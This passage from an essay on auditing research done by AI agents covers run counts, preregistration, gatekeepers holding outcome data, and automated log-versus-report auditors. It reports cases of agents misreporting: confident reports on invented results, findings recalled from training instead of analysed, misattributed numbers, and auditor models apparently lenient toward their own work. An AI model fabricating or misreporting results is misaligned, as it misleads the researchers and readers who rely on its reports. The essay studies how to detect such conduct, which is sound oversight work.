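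The published counts also need checking against the list. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a comparison of coding agents, comes with a table that has one row per run and a program that confirms that every count in the paper matches the table. The public release omits the underlying 43 gigabytes of logs and saved machine states. Outsiders can therefore confirm the arithmetic, but they can check what happened in a run only as far as the released code and audit records allow.

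### Forty runs and one paper

The main weakness of transcript logging is that a team can still leave out whole runs, even if the transcript of each run it submits shows every analysis. Suppose a team studying the invented tutoring app starts 40 runs on the same question. The first eight are a pilot on a colleague's personal account. The team reads the results, rewords the prompt and starts 32 more runs on the project's account. It keeps the transcripts of 12 of these, discards the other 20, and submits one run, which found that the app raised scores with p = 0.04.

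| What the reader has | Runs the reader can count | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The paper | 1 | The other analyses in that run, and 39 other runs |
| The full transcript of the submitted run | 1 | 39 other runs |
| The 12 transcripts that the team kept | 12 | 28 runs |
| Those 12 and the numbered list of runs | 32 | What the 20 discarded runs found, and the pilot |
| The list and a protected transcript for every number | 32 | The pilot |
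| All of these and the bills for the project's account | 32, now confirmed from outside | The pilot |
| All of these and the bills for every account the team used | 40 | What the pilot found, and why the prompt changed |

The number of runs greatly affects how one should read the result. If the app does nothing and each run independently has a 5% chance of reporting a significant benefit, the chance of at least one such report is 46% for 12 runs, 81% for 32 and 87% for 40. Overlap between the runs would lower these figures, as it does for tests on one dataset, and p-hacking within a run would raise them.

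The reworded prompt is harder to detect than the discarded runs. All 32 later transcripts contain the new wording, so they give no sign that an earlier one existed. The log would need every version of the prompt with its date, and a note of who had opened which results by then. Locking the plan before the first run addresses the problem more directly. Fujimura's account of the development runs shows how much a small change in wording can matter. When one version of the instructions dropped computer science as the field and added a sentence about societal problems, 14 of the agent's 15 candidate questions concerned such problems, compared with none in the previous two runs. Other parts of the instructions changed at the same time, so the added sentence may not be the only cause. The paper lists all 13 development runs with the wording each one used for the research area, which the imaginary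 team's readers don't have.

Vaccaro lists other choices of this kind in experiments on AI agents. A researcher can switch to another version of the model after seeing the first results, collect more responses in some conditions than in others, or exclude runs by a criterion chosen afterwards. A researcher can do any of these things even when every transcript is accurate and complete.

A numbered list of runs and a dedicated account make it harder to omit a run by accident, but they will not stop someone from deliberately hiding runs on a second account they pay for themselves. An institution can narrow that gap by paying for all model use centrally, though its records will still miss any account it doesn't know about. A team can therefore support only a limited claim, such as that it has reported every run made with these accounts between these dates. That is still much better than an unqualified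 claim to have reported everything, because an outsider can check it.

### The denominator in FrontierMath Erdős

One mathematics project did publish such a count. In 2026, AI companies and others announced solutions to several open problems, and the mathematician Terence Tao complained that people announce successes and not failures. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call the announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". Their benchmark, published by the research organisation Epoch AI, fixes the denominator at 68 conjectures posed or popularised by Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

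Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports tests of five models on 68 problems. Only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved any, and it solved 2. Epoch also made further attempts with that model, using larger budgets and different settings, and across all attempts it solved 5. The announcement reports the two results in separate tables and states twice that the second is not a benchmark score.

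| | Fixed-budget run | All attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Conjectures solved | 2 of 68 | 5 of 68 |
| Compute cost | roughly $20,000 | over $220,000 |
| Cost per conjecture solved | about $10,000 | at least $44,000 |

Epoch could have truthfully announced that an AI had proved a well-known conjecture for $617, the cost of the one successful attempt at problem 571, without reporting how many attempts were made. Two other attempts at that problem failed, as did 172 attempts at 56 of the 63 conjectures that the model had not solved when the paper came out. If the other seven were each attempted only once, in the benchmark run, the published counts add up to about 199 finished attempts, of which 14 succeeded. Ten of those 14 were repeated solutions of the two problems from the benchmark run.

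Adamczewski and Bloom leave out attempts that ended in infrastructure failures before reaching a verdict, and they don't say how many there were. Nothing suggests that this hid anything, since such failures have little to do with whether a proof was going well, but readers have to take that on trust. A list of every numbered run and its status would close this gap.

The costs show how an innocent discrepancy can be reconciled. OpenAI had not yet published a price for GPT-6 Astra, so Epoch's software used the price of an older model, about half the eventual rate. Attempts that stopped at the $300 limit had actually cost $545 to $572. Epoch recalculated the costs and removed one solution from the benchmark score, a disproof of problem 1 that had cost $405, which was over the limit. The figure of roughly $20,000 matches 68 budgets of $300. At the actual prices, the attempts cost about $36,000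 to $38,000, so an auditor who compared the $20,000 with a bill at those prices would find an unexplained gap large enough to cover most of a second benchmark run. A footnote in the paper explains the difference.

Failed attempts matter less in mathematics than in statistics. A proof that passes the checker is valid whether it took one attempt or a thousand, so the number of attempts affects only conclusions about the model's ability and cost. With the tutoring app, the number of attempts affects how likely the finding is to be true.

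Epoch AI can count only its own attempts at the Erdős problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 conjectures had been solved by 29 October 2026. The page sorts the solutions into those from the benchmark run, those from Epoch's other attempts and those from work done elsewhere. It links to transcripts of Epoch's own attempts where Epoch has published them, but for work done elsewhere it lists only solutions. Epoch acknowledged in its announcement that anyone can try an Erdős problem. Nobody keeps a list of those who tried and failed.

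## Fixing the analysis plan before the agent sees results

Readers can see from a complete log how many analyses an agent ran, but not which one was meant to answer the question. In the tutoring example, the agent reported an analysis that left out pupils who attended less than 80% of lessons. If the team chose that exclusion before anyone looked at the scores, the p-value of 0.04 can be interpreted as usual, and the earlier comparisons are background. But 0.04 is the best of four attempts if the idea came after three disappointing results. A plan dated before the agent first looked at the scores would show which analysis the team had intended to rely on.

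A plan also deals with forking paths, which a log cannot capture. If the researcher fixes every analysis choice before seeing the data, different data could not have changed the test.

A full transcript log lets readers check that the researchers wrote the analysis plan before seeing any results and then followed it, which readers would otherwise have to take on trust.

### What plans changed in human research

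For a Registered Report, a journal reviews the study plan and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared the 71 Registered Reports published in psychology by November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 44% of the Registered Reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

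A 96% rate of positive results is hard to reach without selection. Researchers often aim for 80% statistical power, which means an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size if it exists. Even if every hypothesis in the ordinary papers were true and every study had that much power, only about 80% of the results would have been positive.

The 44% is harder to interpret because Registered Reports lock the analysis but also guarantee publication, which would bring more null results into print even if the plans made no difference. Researchers also choose the format, and may prefer it for hypotheses they doubt. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2024) cites two comparisons that mix Registered Reports with ordinary preregistered studies, and both found smaller gaps. Schäfer and Schwarz found positive results in 64% of preregistered publications and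 79% of the others, and Toth and colleagues found 48% and 66%. This suggests that the guarantee of publication explains much of the gap for Registered Reports. But Schäfer and Schwarz also found similar average effect sizes in Registered Reports and ordinary preregistered papers (0.18 and 0.22), so the plan itself may matter as well.

The effect of the plan is easier to see in large drug trials, because nearly all of them are published. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 US government-funded trials of heart drugs and supplements. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, the measure that serves as a trial's main test. Of the 25 published later, only 2 (8%) did. Before publication, investigators had registered all of the later trials and none of the earlier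 ones in ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry that made them name their primary outcome.

The best evidence that this mattered comes from the later trials. Twelve of the 25 found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If the investigators had been free to call that measure their main result, 12 to 14 trials would have counted as successes, depending on how many of the two actual successes are among the 12. That is 48% to 56%, close to the earlier rate.

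Even so, Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the drop. Routine heart care had improved by 2000, which makes a new drug's benefit harder to detect, and the institute had become more involved in running its trials. Another reason for caution is that investigators probably registered many of the later trials partway through, since ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000 and 18 of the 25 had their first funding before then. Investigators in a blinded trial can still write an honest plan late, because nobody knows which patients received the drug until the end. An agent that already has the data file can compute the result in seconds, so a late plan from an agent is very weak evidence that the analysis was chosen before the result was known.

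Registration also does not guarantee that authors follow the plan. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, compared every trial published in five leading medical journals over six weeks in 2015 with its protocol or registry entry. All five journals endorsed guidelines that tell authors to report every planned outcome and declare any changes. Across 67 trials, authors correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, with openly declared changes counted as correct. They also added 365 outcomes without saying that these were new.

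Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals correction letters about 58 of the trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. *The New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter. Each trial took between one and seven hours to check and needed several readers. Plans seem to help, but someone has to compare them with the reports, and human researchers have mostly left that work to volunteers.

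### Making the plan a condition of access

Human researchers usually hold their own data, so only conscience stops them from looking at it before they fix their analysis plan. An agent can see only the data its harness provides, so the harness can withhold the outcome data until the plan is filed.

For the tutoring study, a gatekeeper outside the project would keep the test scores. The gatekeeper could be a person or a small program that neither the agent nor the team can edit. The agent would get everything else: who had the app, last year's scores and the attendance records. It could see that 69 of the 240 pupils missed more than a fifth of their lessons and decide how to handle them without knowing how that decision affects the result. To test its code, it could use a copy of the scores shuffled at random among the pupils. The code would run normally, but any link between the app and the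 shuffled scores would be due to chance.

Ding and Feng used file hashes to enforce the plan for their greenhouse study. Their software would not start a formal run unless 167 files, the prompts, the identities of the models and several other settings matched hashes they had stored beforehand. They locked the analysis code later, while the simulated campaigns were running but before any scores existed. They also had to keep the test sites secret without being able to swap them, so they combined the random seed that generates the sites with some random text and published a hash of the result, known as a salted hash. Nobody can feasibly work out the seed from this hash, but once they reveal the seed and the text, anyone can confirm that they did not change the seed.

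The lock did not cover the preregistration documents. Ding and Feng had uploaded these before the run and recorded their hashes afterwards, so the omission probably did no harm. But a team can easily make the mistake of locking all its code while leaving the primary test specified in a text file that anyone can edit.

The finance project whose interrupted runs appeared earlier divided the work so that no agent could adjust the analysis to suit the result. In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, Gao and Xiao took 324 papers about natural experiments, such as a new law that affects some firms and not others. They wanted to know how many of the published claims survive when an analyst makes different but defensible choices. The work on each paper went roughly as follows:

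1. Agents rebuilt the dataset. They were not allowed to regress any outcome on the treatment, so they could not adjust the sample until an effect appeared.
2. Another agent reproduced the paper's main estimate.
3. An agent listed the choices open to an analyst. The median paper had 26 choices with 215 options between them.
4. A separate agent, the choice auditor, rated every option as valid, questionable or invalid. It combined the acceptable options for the four to eight most important choices into a grid, typically of 192 specifications, and fixed the method for calculating p-values.
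5. Only then did an agent estimate the whole grid.

These rules keep the agents from seeing the results of alternative analyses, but they don't hide the original result. The agent that listed the choices had seen the paper and its reproduction, so it could have favoured options that would help or hurt the published claim. The auditor's written rubric limits this but doesn't rule it out. Someone also needs to check that the agents obeyed the ban on regressions, which is easy with a full transcript because it can be searched for the forbidden command.

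Preregistering a grid of specifications shows readers how much a result varies across them, whereas a single preregistered analysis may be a lucky choice. Among the claims that Gao and Xiao could reproduce, the paper's own specification kept its sign and a p-value below 0.10 in 81% of cases, with p-values calculated by the auditor's method. The average share of specifications that met the same standard was 64% with one choice changed and 47% with three or more changed. The plan also needs a rule for combining the results, or the authors can pick from the grid afterwards.

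### Contracts that a computer can read

Ashton proposes an "Analysis Contract" for people who ask a chatbot to estimate causal effects. Before the chatbot runs anything, the analyst writes down what the method requires of the data and checks whether the dataset meets those requirements. If the dataset fails one, the contract specifies whether to stop, add a sensitivity analysis or follow further requirements. The analyst also names one primary analysis, the findings that would cast doubt on it, and what the report will disclose regardless of the result. The checklist is good, but no software enforces it. Ashton warns that a chatbot asked whether the data meet the requirements can confidently say yes because the analyst seems to want that answer.

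Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, turned the idea into a file that software can check. Their system, ABE-Ralph, makes agents reproduce published machine-learning experiments under a contract that lists the required components, the minimum amount of data, the methods to compare and the measure of success. Afterwards it compares the results with the published ones, looks for logical shortcuts, and parses the code for each required component. The contract also limits how an agent may respond to problems. If the computer runs out of memory, the agent may process fewer images at a time but may not shrink them, since that would change the experiment. Such rules address the undisclosed cuts to datasets that Luo and colleagues found.

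Yu and colleagues can take their constraints from an existing paper. In a new study, the team has to write them. A contract for the tutoring study might look like this:

| Item | What the contract specifies | What software can check |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Average test score | Which columns the code reads |
| Sample | All 240 pupils | The number of rows in the final model |
| Adjustment | Last year's score and nothing else | The variables in the model |
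| Verdict | The app helps if the difference is positive and p < 0.05 | Whether the report's conclusion follows the rule |
| Runs | One, with a rerun only after a crash | The numbered list of runs |

Under this contract, the study's result is the one from step 3 of the transcript, a difference of 1.3 points with a p-value of 0.21. The agent could still report the 2.5-point difference among regular attenders, but as an exploratory finding. The software can confirm that nobody decided whether to exclude frequent absentees after seeing the scores, but it cannot determine whether excluding them would have been the better plan.

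### Vaccaro's template

Vaccaro designed a more detailed template, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, for experiments in which language models are the subjects. Her simulation of how an irrelevant number sways models' answers shows why she thinks the template is necessary. The simulation has 2,430 specifications, one for each combination of nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the irrelevant number and the answer, three ways of presenting the number, five questions and two rules for outliers. She measured the effect on an index where 0 means no pull towards the number and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The results ranged from below 0 to above 1.

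When models differ that much, a researcher could pick three from different companies that all behave much like people and present their agreement as a robustness check. The template therefore requires authors to list every model, prompt and setting in a robustness check beforehand and to report all of them.

Most of the template also suits experiments run by agents, although the agent is then the analyst rather than the subject. Authors list the exact model version, settings, compute limits and full prompts. These belong in a research agent's plan because, as Bertran and colleagues showed, a prompt can change the conclusion. Authors also report how many prompts and models they tried in pilot tests, and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. If the design adapts during the experiment, they write the rules in advance, such as switching to harder questions if accuracy exceeds 90%. The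 template's rules for refusals and malformed answers can be adapted for crashed runs.

One item that needs rewriting is Vaccaro's request that authors confirm data collection has not begun. That request makes sense when the data do not exist until somebody runs the models, but a research agent often works on a dataset that has been available for years. The agent's plan should instead record who has had access to the outcome data and since when.

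Vaccaro also answers two arguments against preregistering cheap experiments. Horton and colleagues see little benefit in it when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. She replies that expense used to discourage people from trying everything, and preregistration now has to do that instead. Others say that authors need only publish their code, since anyone can rerun it. She answers that the code reproduces only the path the authors ended up choosing. That reply is weaker when authors release a full log, which also contains the abandoned paths, though the log still doesn't establish which path they meant to take.

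### A minimal protocol

The following protocol combines these measures. It assumes that every run has a number and that an outsider holds fingerprints of the log taken at regular intervals.

1. The team states its question and gives the dataset to the gatekeeper, who removes the outcomes.
2. The agent explores what remains and tests its code on shuffled outcomes. The harness numbers and records these runs like any others.
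3. The team or the agent writes the plan. It contains the hypothesis, one primary analysis (or a grid with a rule for combining the results), the exclusions, the rule for the verdict, the prompt, the model version and the number of runs. The code and the history of pilot runs go with it.
4. A second agent that has not seen the code writes its own program from the text of the plan. If the two programs give different answers on the shuffled data, the plan is too vague and goes back to step 3.
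5. The harness computes hashes of the plan, code, prompts and data and deposits them, together with the plan, in a public registry.
6. The gatekeeper confirms that the hashes match, releases the outcomes and records the time.
7. The harness runs the locked code and stores the primary result before the agent sees any outcomes.
8. The agent may then explore as it likes. The harness labels everything after the release as exploratory.
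9. The report gives the primary result first, whatever it is, then any changes to the plan, then the exploratory findings.

The second agent in step 4 should use a different language model. Two copies of the same model may fill a gap in the plan the same way, and the gap would go unnoticed.

### How to defeat it

A team could file many plans and mention only the one that worked. A careful plan may take a person days, but an agent can write one in minutes. Suppose 14 plans each test a different outcome that the app does not affect. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one comes out significant is about 51%. The published paper would then link to a genuine plan with an early date and matching hashes. A public registry helps only if readers can find every plan filed for the same data, including those that led to no paper. The gatekeeper can count the plans more easily, because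 none can be run on the outcomes without it. It could release the outcomes once, for all the plans on file at that moment, and publish the number of plans so that readers could correct the p-values for it. A gatekeeper can't do this if the dataset is already public.

The team could also run the whole study in secret, find an analysis that gives the result it wants and then file a plan for it. Vaccaro concedes that dishonest researchers can lie about their pilots, though she thinks a written declaration makes lying riskier. The gatekeeper can't prevent this if the team has kept a copy of the scores. The gatekeeper needs some data that the team has never had, such as the scores of half the pupils, sent straight from the schools. The agent can then explore one half openly and test its plan on the other. Testing on 120 pupils instead of 240 increases the standard error by a factor of √2, or about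 41%, so the study may miss a real effect.

Fresh data are very easy to generate in a simulation, so Ding and Feng could develop their methods on separate sites and weather years. They still changed the study after their pilot. They had planned to compare the language models with a standard optimisation program, but in the pilot that program did worse than a fixed greenhouse setting that needed no experiments. They replaced it with a stronger program that starts from that setting. They disclose the change and say that the language models' results played no part in the decision. Readers may think the new comparison is too demanding, but they can see how it was chosen.

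An early and honest plan can also be too vague to constrain the analysis. The plan "We will adjust for relevant background variables and exclude pupils with poor attendance" allows three reasonable attendance thresholds and perhaps four sets of variables, or 12 possible analyses. In Ashton's insurance example, all four versions of the analysis would satisfy a plan to "estimate the change in unnecessary scans among eligible members". Writing the plan as code removes most of this freedom, and step 4 is meant to catch the rest.

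Amendments are harder to police, because some of them are necessary. A rule against all changes would force teams to publish results they know to be wrong. The error that Ding and Feng found partway through was in the order of some inputs, and it had weakened the optimisation program. They corrected it after the first results were in. This is how far the language models fell short of the program before and after the correction, in euros per square metre:

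| Language model | Original shortfall | Corrected shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.09 (p < 0.001) | 5.60 (p < 0.001) |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 2.05 (p = 0.044) | 4.71 (p < 0.001) |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 1.43 (p = 0.29) | 3.99 (p < 0.001) |

The correction strengthened the paper's main finding and turned a null result into a significant one, which would concern a suspicious reader. It is still convincing because the error had roughly doubled a prediction tool's mistakes on separate development data, and Ding and Feng analysed the corrected data with code they had already locked. Any amendment should include its date, the reason for it, who had seen which results, and the answer under the original plan.

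None of these steps removes what an agent's model learned in training. Researchers have written about the football referee dataset for years. A model trained on those papers may have learned that most teams found bias, and even which analyses favoured that conclusion, so hiding the outcome column does not make its plan blind. Gao and Xiao forbade their agents to read critiques or replications of the paper they were analysing, which controls what an agent looks up during a run but not what its model learned earlier. A team can ask the model to predict the result before giving it any data. A confident and accurate prediction suggests that the training data included the result, but a poor prediction does not prove that it didn't. It is safer to use data that did not exist when the developer trained the model, such as a new round of a survey.

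### Room for exploration

A strict plan may waste an agent's ability to explore. An agent can notice that the app seems to work only in schools with fast internet and follow this up within seconds. If the plan settles everything beforehand, an ordinary script could do the job. Vaccaro takes a version of this objection seriously, since some important findings about language models came from unplanned exploration. She replies that preregistration allows exploration as long as authors label it, and that they can test a surprising result in a new study with its own plan.

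Some evidence suggests that fixing the analysis plan in advance does not make research dull. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 Registered Reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the Registered Reports much higher for rigour and found no difference in novelty or creativity. These ratings cover only papers that researchers chose to write, so they cannot show whether the format discourages researchers from pursuing riskier ideas.

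Labelling exploratory analyses works best when new data are easy to get. The agent can explore the first batch, file a plan for testing its most interesting finding, and run the test on the next batch. If the question concerns a single past event, such as one country's school closures, there are no new data to test the finding on, and only the label warns readers that it is untested.

Authors also labeled only about 14% of their new outcomes as new in the trials that Goldacre and colleagues checked, although the guidelines required it. A harness can apply the label automatically because it records when the gatekeeper released the outcome data. It cannot make the authors repeat the label in the abstract, so someone still has to compare the paper with the plan and the log.

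## Checking a report against the full log with an automated auditor

Volunteers needed up to seven hours to compare a single drug trial with its plan, and few people will read an agent's log that closely. An automated auditor can do most of the reading. It is a language model, often combined with fixed checks in code, that searches transcripts for faults in the research or the report. Whether it can detect selective reporting depends on where it starts.

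### Two directions of audit

In a report-to-log audit, the auditor searches the log for the work behind each claim in the report. In a log-to-report audit, it searches the report for each experiment in the log. The invented tutoring study shows the difference. Its report was a single sentence: "Among regular attenders, the app raised scores by 2.5 points (p = 0.04)."

A report-to-log audit of that sentence goes as follows:

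1. List the claims that someone could check: the 2.5 points, the p-value and the restriction to regular attenders.
2. Find the output that contains each number. Both numbers come from step 5 of the transcript.
3. Read the code behind that output. It dropped the pupils who attended less than 80% of lessons, as the sentence implies. It also adjusted for last year's score, which the sentence should mention.
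4. Run the code again on the saved data and compare the results.

Apart from the missing adjustment, the report passes. Both numbers are real and belong to the analysis that the agent described.

A log-to-report audit starts at the other end:

1. Take the numbered list of runs and check that each run has a transcript and a place in the report.
2. List every analysis in those transcripts, including any inside a loop in a script.
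3. Merge duplicates, such as a rerun after a crash.
4. Look for each analysis in the report.
5. For each missing analysis, look for a reason, and check whether anyone recorded it before seeing the result.

| Analysis in the log | Result | In the report? | Reason for leaving it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average scores, all pupils | p = 0.38 | No | None recorded |
| The same, adjusted for last year's score | p = 0.21 | No | None recorded |
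| Pass rates, all pupils | p = 0.53 | No | None recorded |
| Adjusted scores, regular attenders only | p = 0.04 | Yes | |

The report accounts for one of four analyses. If the list shows that this was the ninth run on the question, the auditor still has to look for the other eight.

Only a log-to-report audit, which checks whether each logged experiment appears in the report, can find unreported experiments. A report-to-log audit checks only what the report claims, so even a flawless one could pass a report that gives the best of forty runs and omits the rest. But a log-to-report audit won't catch a result that the agent made up, because an experiment that never happened isn't in the log. Both audits are therefore needed.

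The audit also needs a rule for what counts as an analysis. Agents constantly test scripts on a few rows of data, and these tests don't belong in the paper. An auditor that treats each one as an omission will flag every study, but if authors can dismiss any run as a test, they can still leave out results they should report. One workable rule is to count a run as an analysis if it produced an estimate from the real outcome data. All four analyses of the tutoring app count under this rule.

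A team can make the task easier by submitting a table with one row per analysis, each with its run number and step. A short program can then confirm that every run on the list has a row. The language model only has to judge whether the table omits an analysis within a run, and whether the rows and the stated reasons are fair. Without the table, the model must also work out from the prose which of several similar experiments a sentence refers to.

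### Tracing numbers back to their source

The obvious way to check a report against the log is to search the agent's files for each reported number. *Into the Unknown*, a public benchmark in which nine agents each tried to write follow-ups to fifteen recent scientific papers, is a good test of this method because the organisers released the agents' full working directories. *Beyond fabrication* took 256 numbers from 18 of these submissions and labelled by hand where each had come from. It excluded 45 that were settings rather than results, or extraction errors. Of the remaining 211, it traced 158 to the result that the submission described. Another 47 were in the agent's files but belonged to something else, and 6 had no source there.

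The 47 misattributed numbers followed a few patterns. Agents presented a standard deviation as a mean, or the baseline's score as the new method's. Some reported the result of one random seed as the average over several, which could hide selection if that seed happened to score well. Of the 6 numbers without a source, some came from earlier literature, and the agent may have calculated others while writing and never saved them, so even these were not necessarily invented.

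A plain search for the number accepts 87% to 95% of unsupported numbers, because most of them do appear somewhere. The automated auditor therefore also compares the words around a number in the paper with the label on the matching value in the result files, ignoring the agent's own notes and prose. It then repeats the search with up to ten decoys, which are copies of the number with the final digits shifted slightly up or down. It certifies a number only if the words overlap enough and the real value scores higher than every decoy.

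One submitted paper reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits. A results file contained 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits", so the program certified it. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000 for an encoder. That value appeared 24 times in the agent's files, but the closest match was a configuration setting, so the program did not certify it.

Of the 85 numbers the program certified, 78 (92%) were traceable according to the human labels. But it certifies only about a third of the traceable numbers in a typical paper. Most of the numbers it left uncertified were also traceable, so a lack of certification is not evidence that a number is false. The evaluation also left out numbers with a single significant digit, because they match too many unrelated entries. These include the tutoring study's p-value of 0.04 and many of the p-values that readers most want to check.

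A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, had the opposite strengths. Given the same excerpts as the human annotators, it recognised 95% of the traceable numbers but also accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed ones. The program accepted 7 of the 53 numbers that lacked proper support. In the part of the sample not used for tuning, 51 of the 52 numbers that both accepted were right. It seems sensible to let the program certify what it can and use the model to sort the rest for a human reader.

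In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked four agents to reproduce one result from each of 100 machine-learning papers, then audited each whole run by checking the agent's report against the log. Their auditor, Claude Sonnet 5, reads the transcript and the saved files and does not assume that anything in the final report is true. For each number, it looks for the command that generated it and checks that the agent used the right data and procedure. If the record doesn't settle a claim, the auditor recalculates the result from the saved outputs, but it never repeats the experiment. Fixed code limits the auditor's discretion by setting a run's score to zero whenever the auditor records a serious fault, such as a number copied from the original paper.

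Three people graded the 396 runs that had started, one person per run, without seeing the auditor's scores. The auditor agreed with them on whether the agent had reproduced the result at an F1 of 0.82. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the auditor's positive verdicts that the graders shared) and recall (the share of the graders' positive verdicts that the auditor also reached). This score is respectable, but it has little bearing on selective reporting, because Salunkhe and colleagues chose the one result that mattered before any agent started, so the agents could not choose which finding to report.

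*Many AI Analysts* used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to audit the full transcript of each run. Bertran and colleagues added the auditor because some agents in their pilot had written confident reports on invented results, while others had recalled published findings from training instead of analysing the data. The auditor scored each run from 0 to 10 on 13 aspects of method and gave an overall verdict, passing 3,303 of the 4,946 runs. In its written reasons, it mentioned searches through many specifications, which nobody can see without the log, far more often when the prompt had asked for supporting evidence.

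But the auditor judged each run separately, so it cannot detect when someone has repeated a neutral prompt and published only the answer they liked best. To detect that, it must be given the list of runs and asked about the project as a whole.

The auditor's verdicts are also an uncertain measure of quality, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the four models that carried out the analyses and so audited its own work. It rejected 18% of its own runs and between 26% and 48% of the other models' runs. This may be because it was the best analyst or because it was lenient towards work that resembled its own. Bertran and colleagues say it is still unclear how best to evaluate such auditors.

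### What the log adds

Luo and colleagues measured how much seeing the log helps an auditor detect four faults: choosing easy benchmarks, training on the test data (data leakage), misusing metrics, and selecting studies by their test results, the form of selective reporting they had found with the reversed scores. For each fault, they assembled 200 cases from the work of their two research agents, 100 with the fault and 100 without. An auditor built on an early version of Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each case had the fault, once from the paper alone and once from the paper, the logs and the code.

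Overall accuracy rose from 51% to 74%. Since half the cases had the fault, tossing a coin would have scored about 50%. The true positive rate is the share of faulty studies that the auditor flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of sound studies that it flagged by mistake:

| Fault | True positives, paper alone | True positives, with logs and code | False positives, paper alone | False positives, with logs and code |
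|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 67% | 87% | 52% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 83% | 56% | 22% |
| Misused metrics | 42% | 76% | 44% | 29% |
| Selective reporting | 32% | 67% | 25% | 27% |

For selective reporting, the true positive rate more than doubled, but the auditor still missed a third of the cases even though the log contained the evidence. The false positive rate stayed near 26%, while it fell for the other three faults. A likely reason is that the auditor can rule out data leakage by checking in the code that the training data excluded the test set. But the log of an honest study usually contains experiments that the paper omits for good reasons, and an auditor can mistake these for selective reporting.

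The two agents seldom or never leaked data or misused metrics by themselves, so Luo and colleagues planted these faults by hand. To create leakage, they edited the code so that the training set included the test set, then changed the logs to match. Investigators know the right answer when they plant a fault, but a planted fault may be cruder than one that arises naturally, so the high scores for data leakage may be too optimistic.

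The 67% score for selective reporting may overstate how well this auditor would detect ordinary omissions. Luo and colleagues gave the auditor four rules for detecting selective reporting. Three concern a test score that is suspiciously better than the training and validation scores, which is the pattern their reversal experiment had created. Only one is to look for several runs in the logs and check whether the paper reports just the best. An agent that tried 20 reasonable models and reported only the luckiest might not show the suspicious pattern. However, the prompt they printed for this fault ends with a question about whether the paper involves "data leakage", presumably a copying slip. If the auditor received that wording, the score may be too low. The model also dates from May 2025, and current models would probably do better.

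### How many flags are right

An editor who receives a flag wants to know how likely it is that the study really is selective. That depends on how common selective studies are as well as on the auditor. If a share *b* of studies is selective, then

share of flags that are right = *b* × TPR / (*b* × TPR + (1 − *b*) × FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. With Luo and colleagues' rates of 67% and 27%, this is what happens to 1,000 studies:

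| | If 10% are selective | If 50% are selective |
|---|---|---|
| Selective studies flagged | 67 of 100 | 335 of 500 |
| Sound studies flagged | 243 of 900 | 135 of 500 |
| Share of flags that are right | 22% | 71% |

If one study in ten is selective, an editor who received 1,000 papers and rejected every flagged one would turn away 67 selective studies and 243 sound ones, and would miss the other 33 selective studies. About 22% of the flags would be right, compared with about 12% when the auditor sees only the paper and 10% when papers are chosen at random.

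The true share of selective studies is unknown, and it surely varies with the prompt and the pressure on whoever started the run. Even if half of all studies were selective, more than a quarter of the accusations would be false, which is far too many for an automatic penalty.

If 10% of studies are selective and the editor wants nine out of ten flags to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall from 27% to about 0.8%, with the true positive rate unchanged. If a second auditor had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, flags raised by both auditors would still be right only 41% of the time, and they would catch only 45 of the 100 selective studies. Two language models probably make some of the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller.

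An auditor is much more useful when it points to the evidence than when it gives a verdict. A reader who learns only that the tutoring study is "selective" has to search the transcript. If the auditor lists steps 2, 3 and 4 as missing from the report, the reader can check the claim in a minute and dismiss it if it is wrong.

### An auditor with two agents

Siow, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *RIDAR*, built an auditor that has to cite line numbers for everything it finds. They define 14 types of research integrity violation, which range from presenting known ideas as new to inventing results. Two agents look for them in a finished transcript:

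1. The Analyzer reads the transcript segment by segment. It keeps a notebook of the task's goals, the limits on the agent and every result, including failed and unfinished experiments.
2. For each segment, it works through 22 fixed questions and compares what the agent did or wrote with the earlier record. It proposes each suspected violation with the lines that support it.
3. The Verifier checks each proposal in the transcript. It accepts the proposal, divides it into separate violations or returns it with a reason, and the Analyzer can then revise or withdraw it.
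4. When the Analyzer has finished, the Verifier reads the whole transcript for violations that the Analyzer missed.
5. The final list contains only the findings that both agents accept.

Fixed code ensures that the Analyzer covers every segment and answers every question. The code also checks the cited lines and numbers. Siow and colleagues used GLM-5.3 for the Analyzer and GPT-5.6 Sol for the Verifier because language models tend to favour their own output, a bias that may have affected *Many AI Analysts*.

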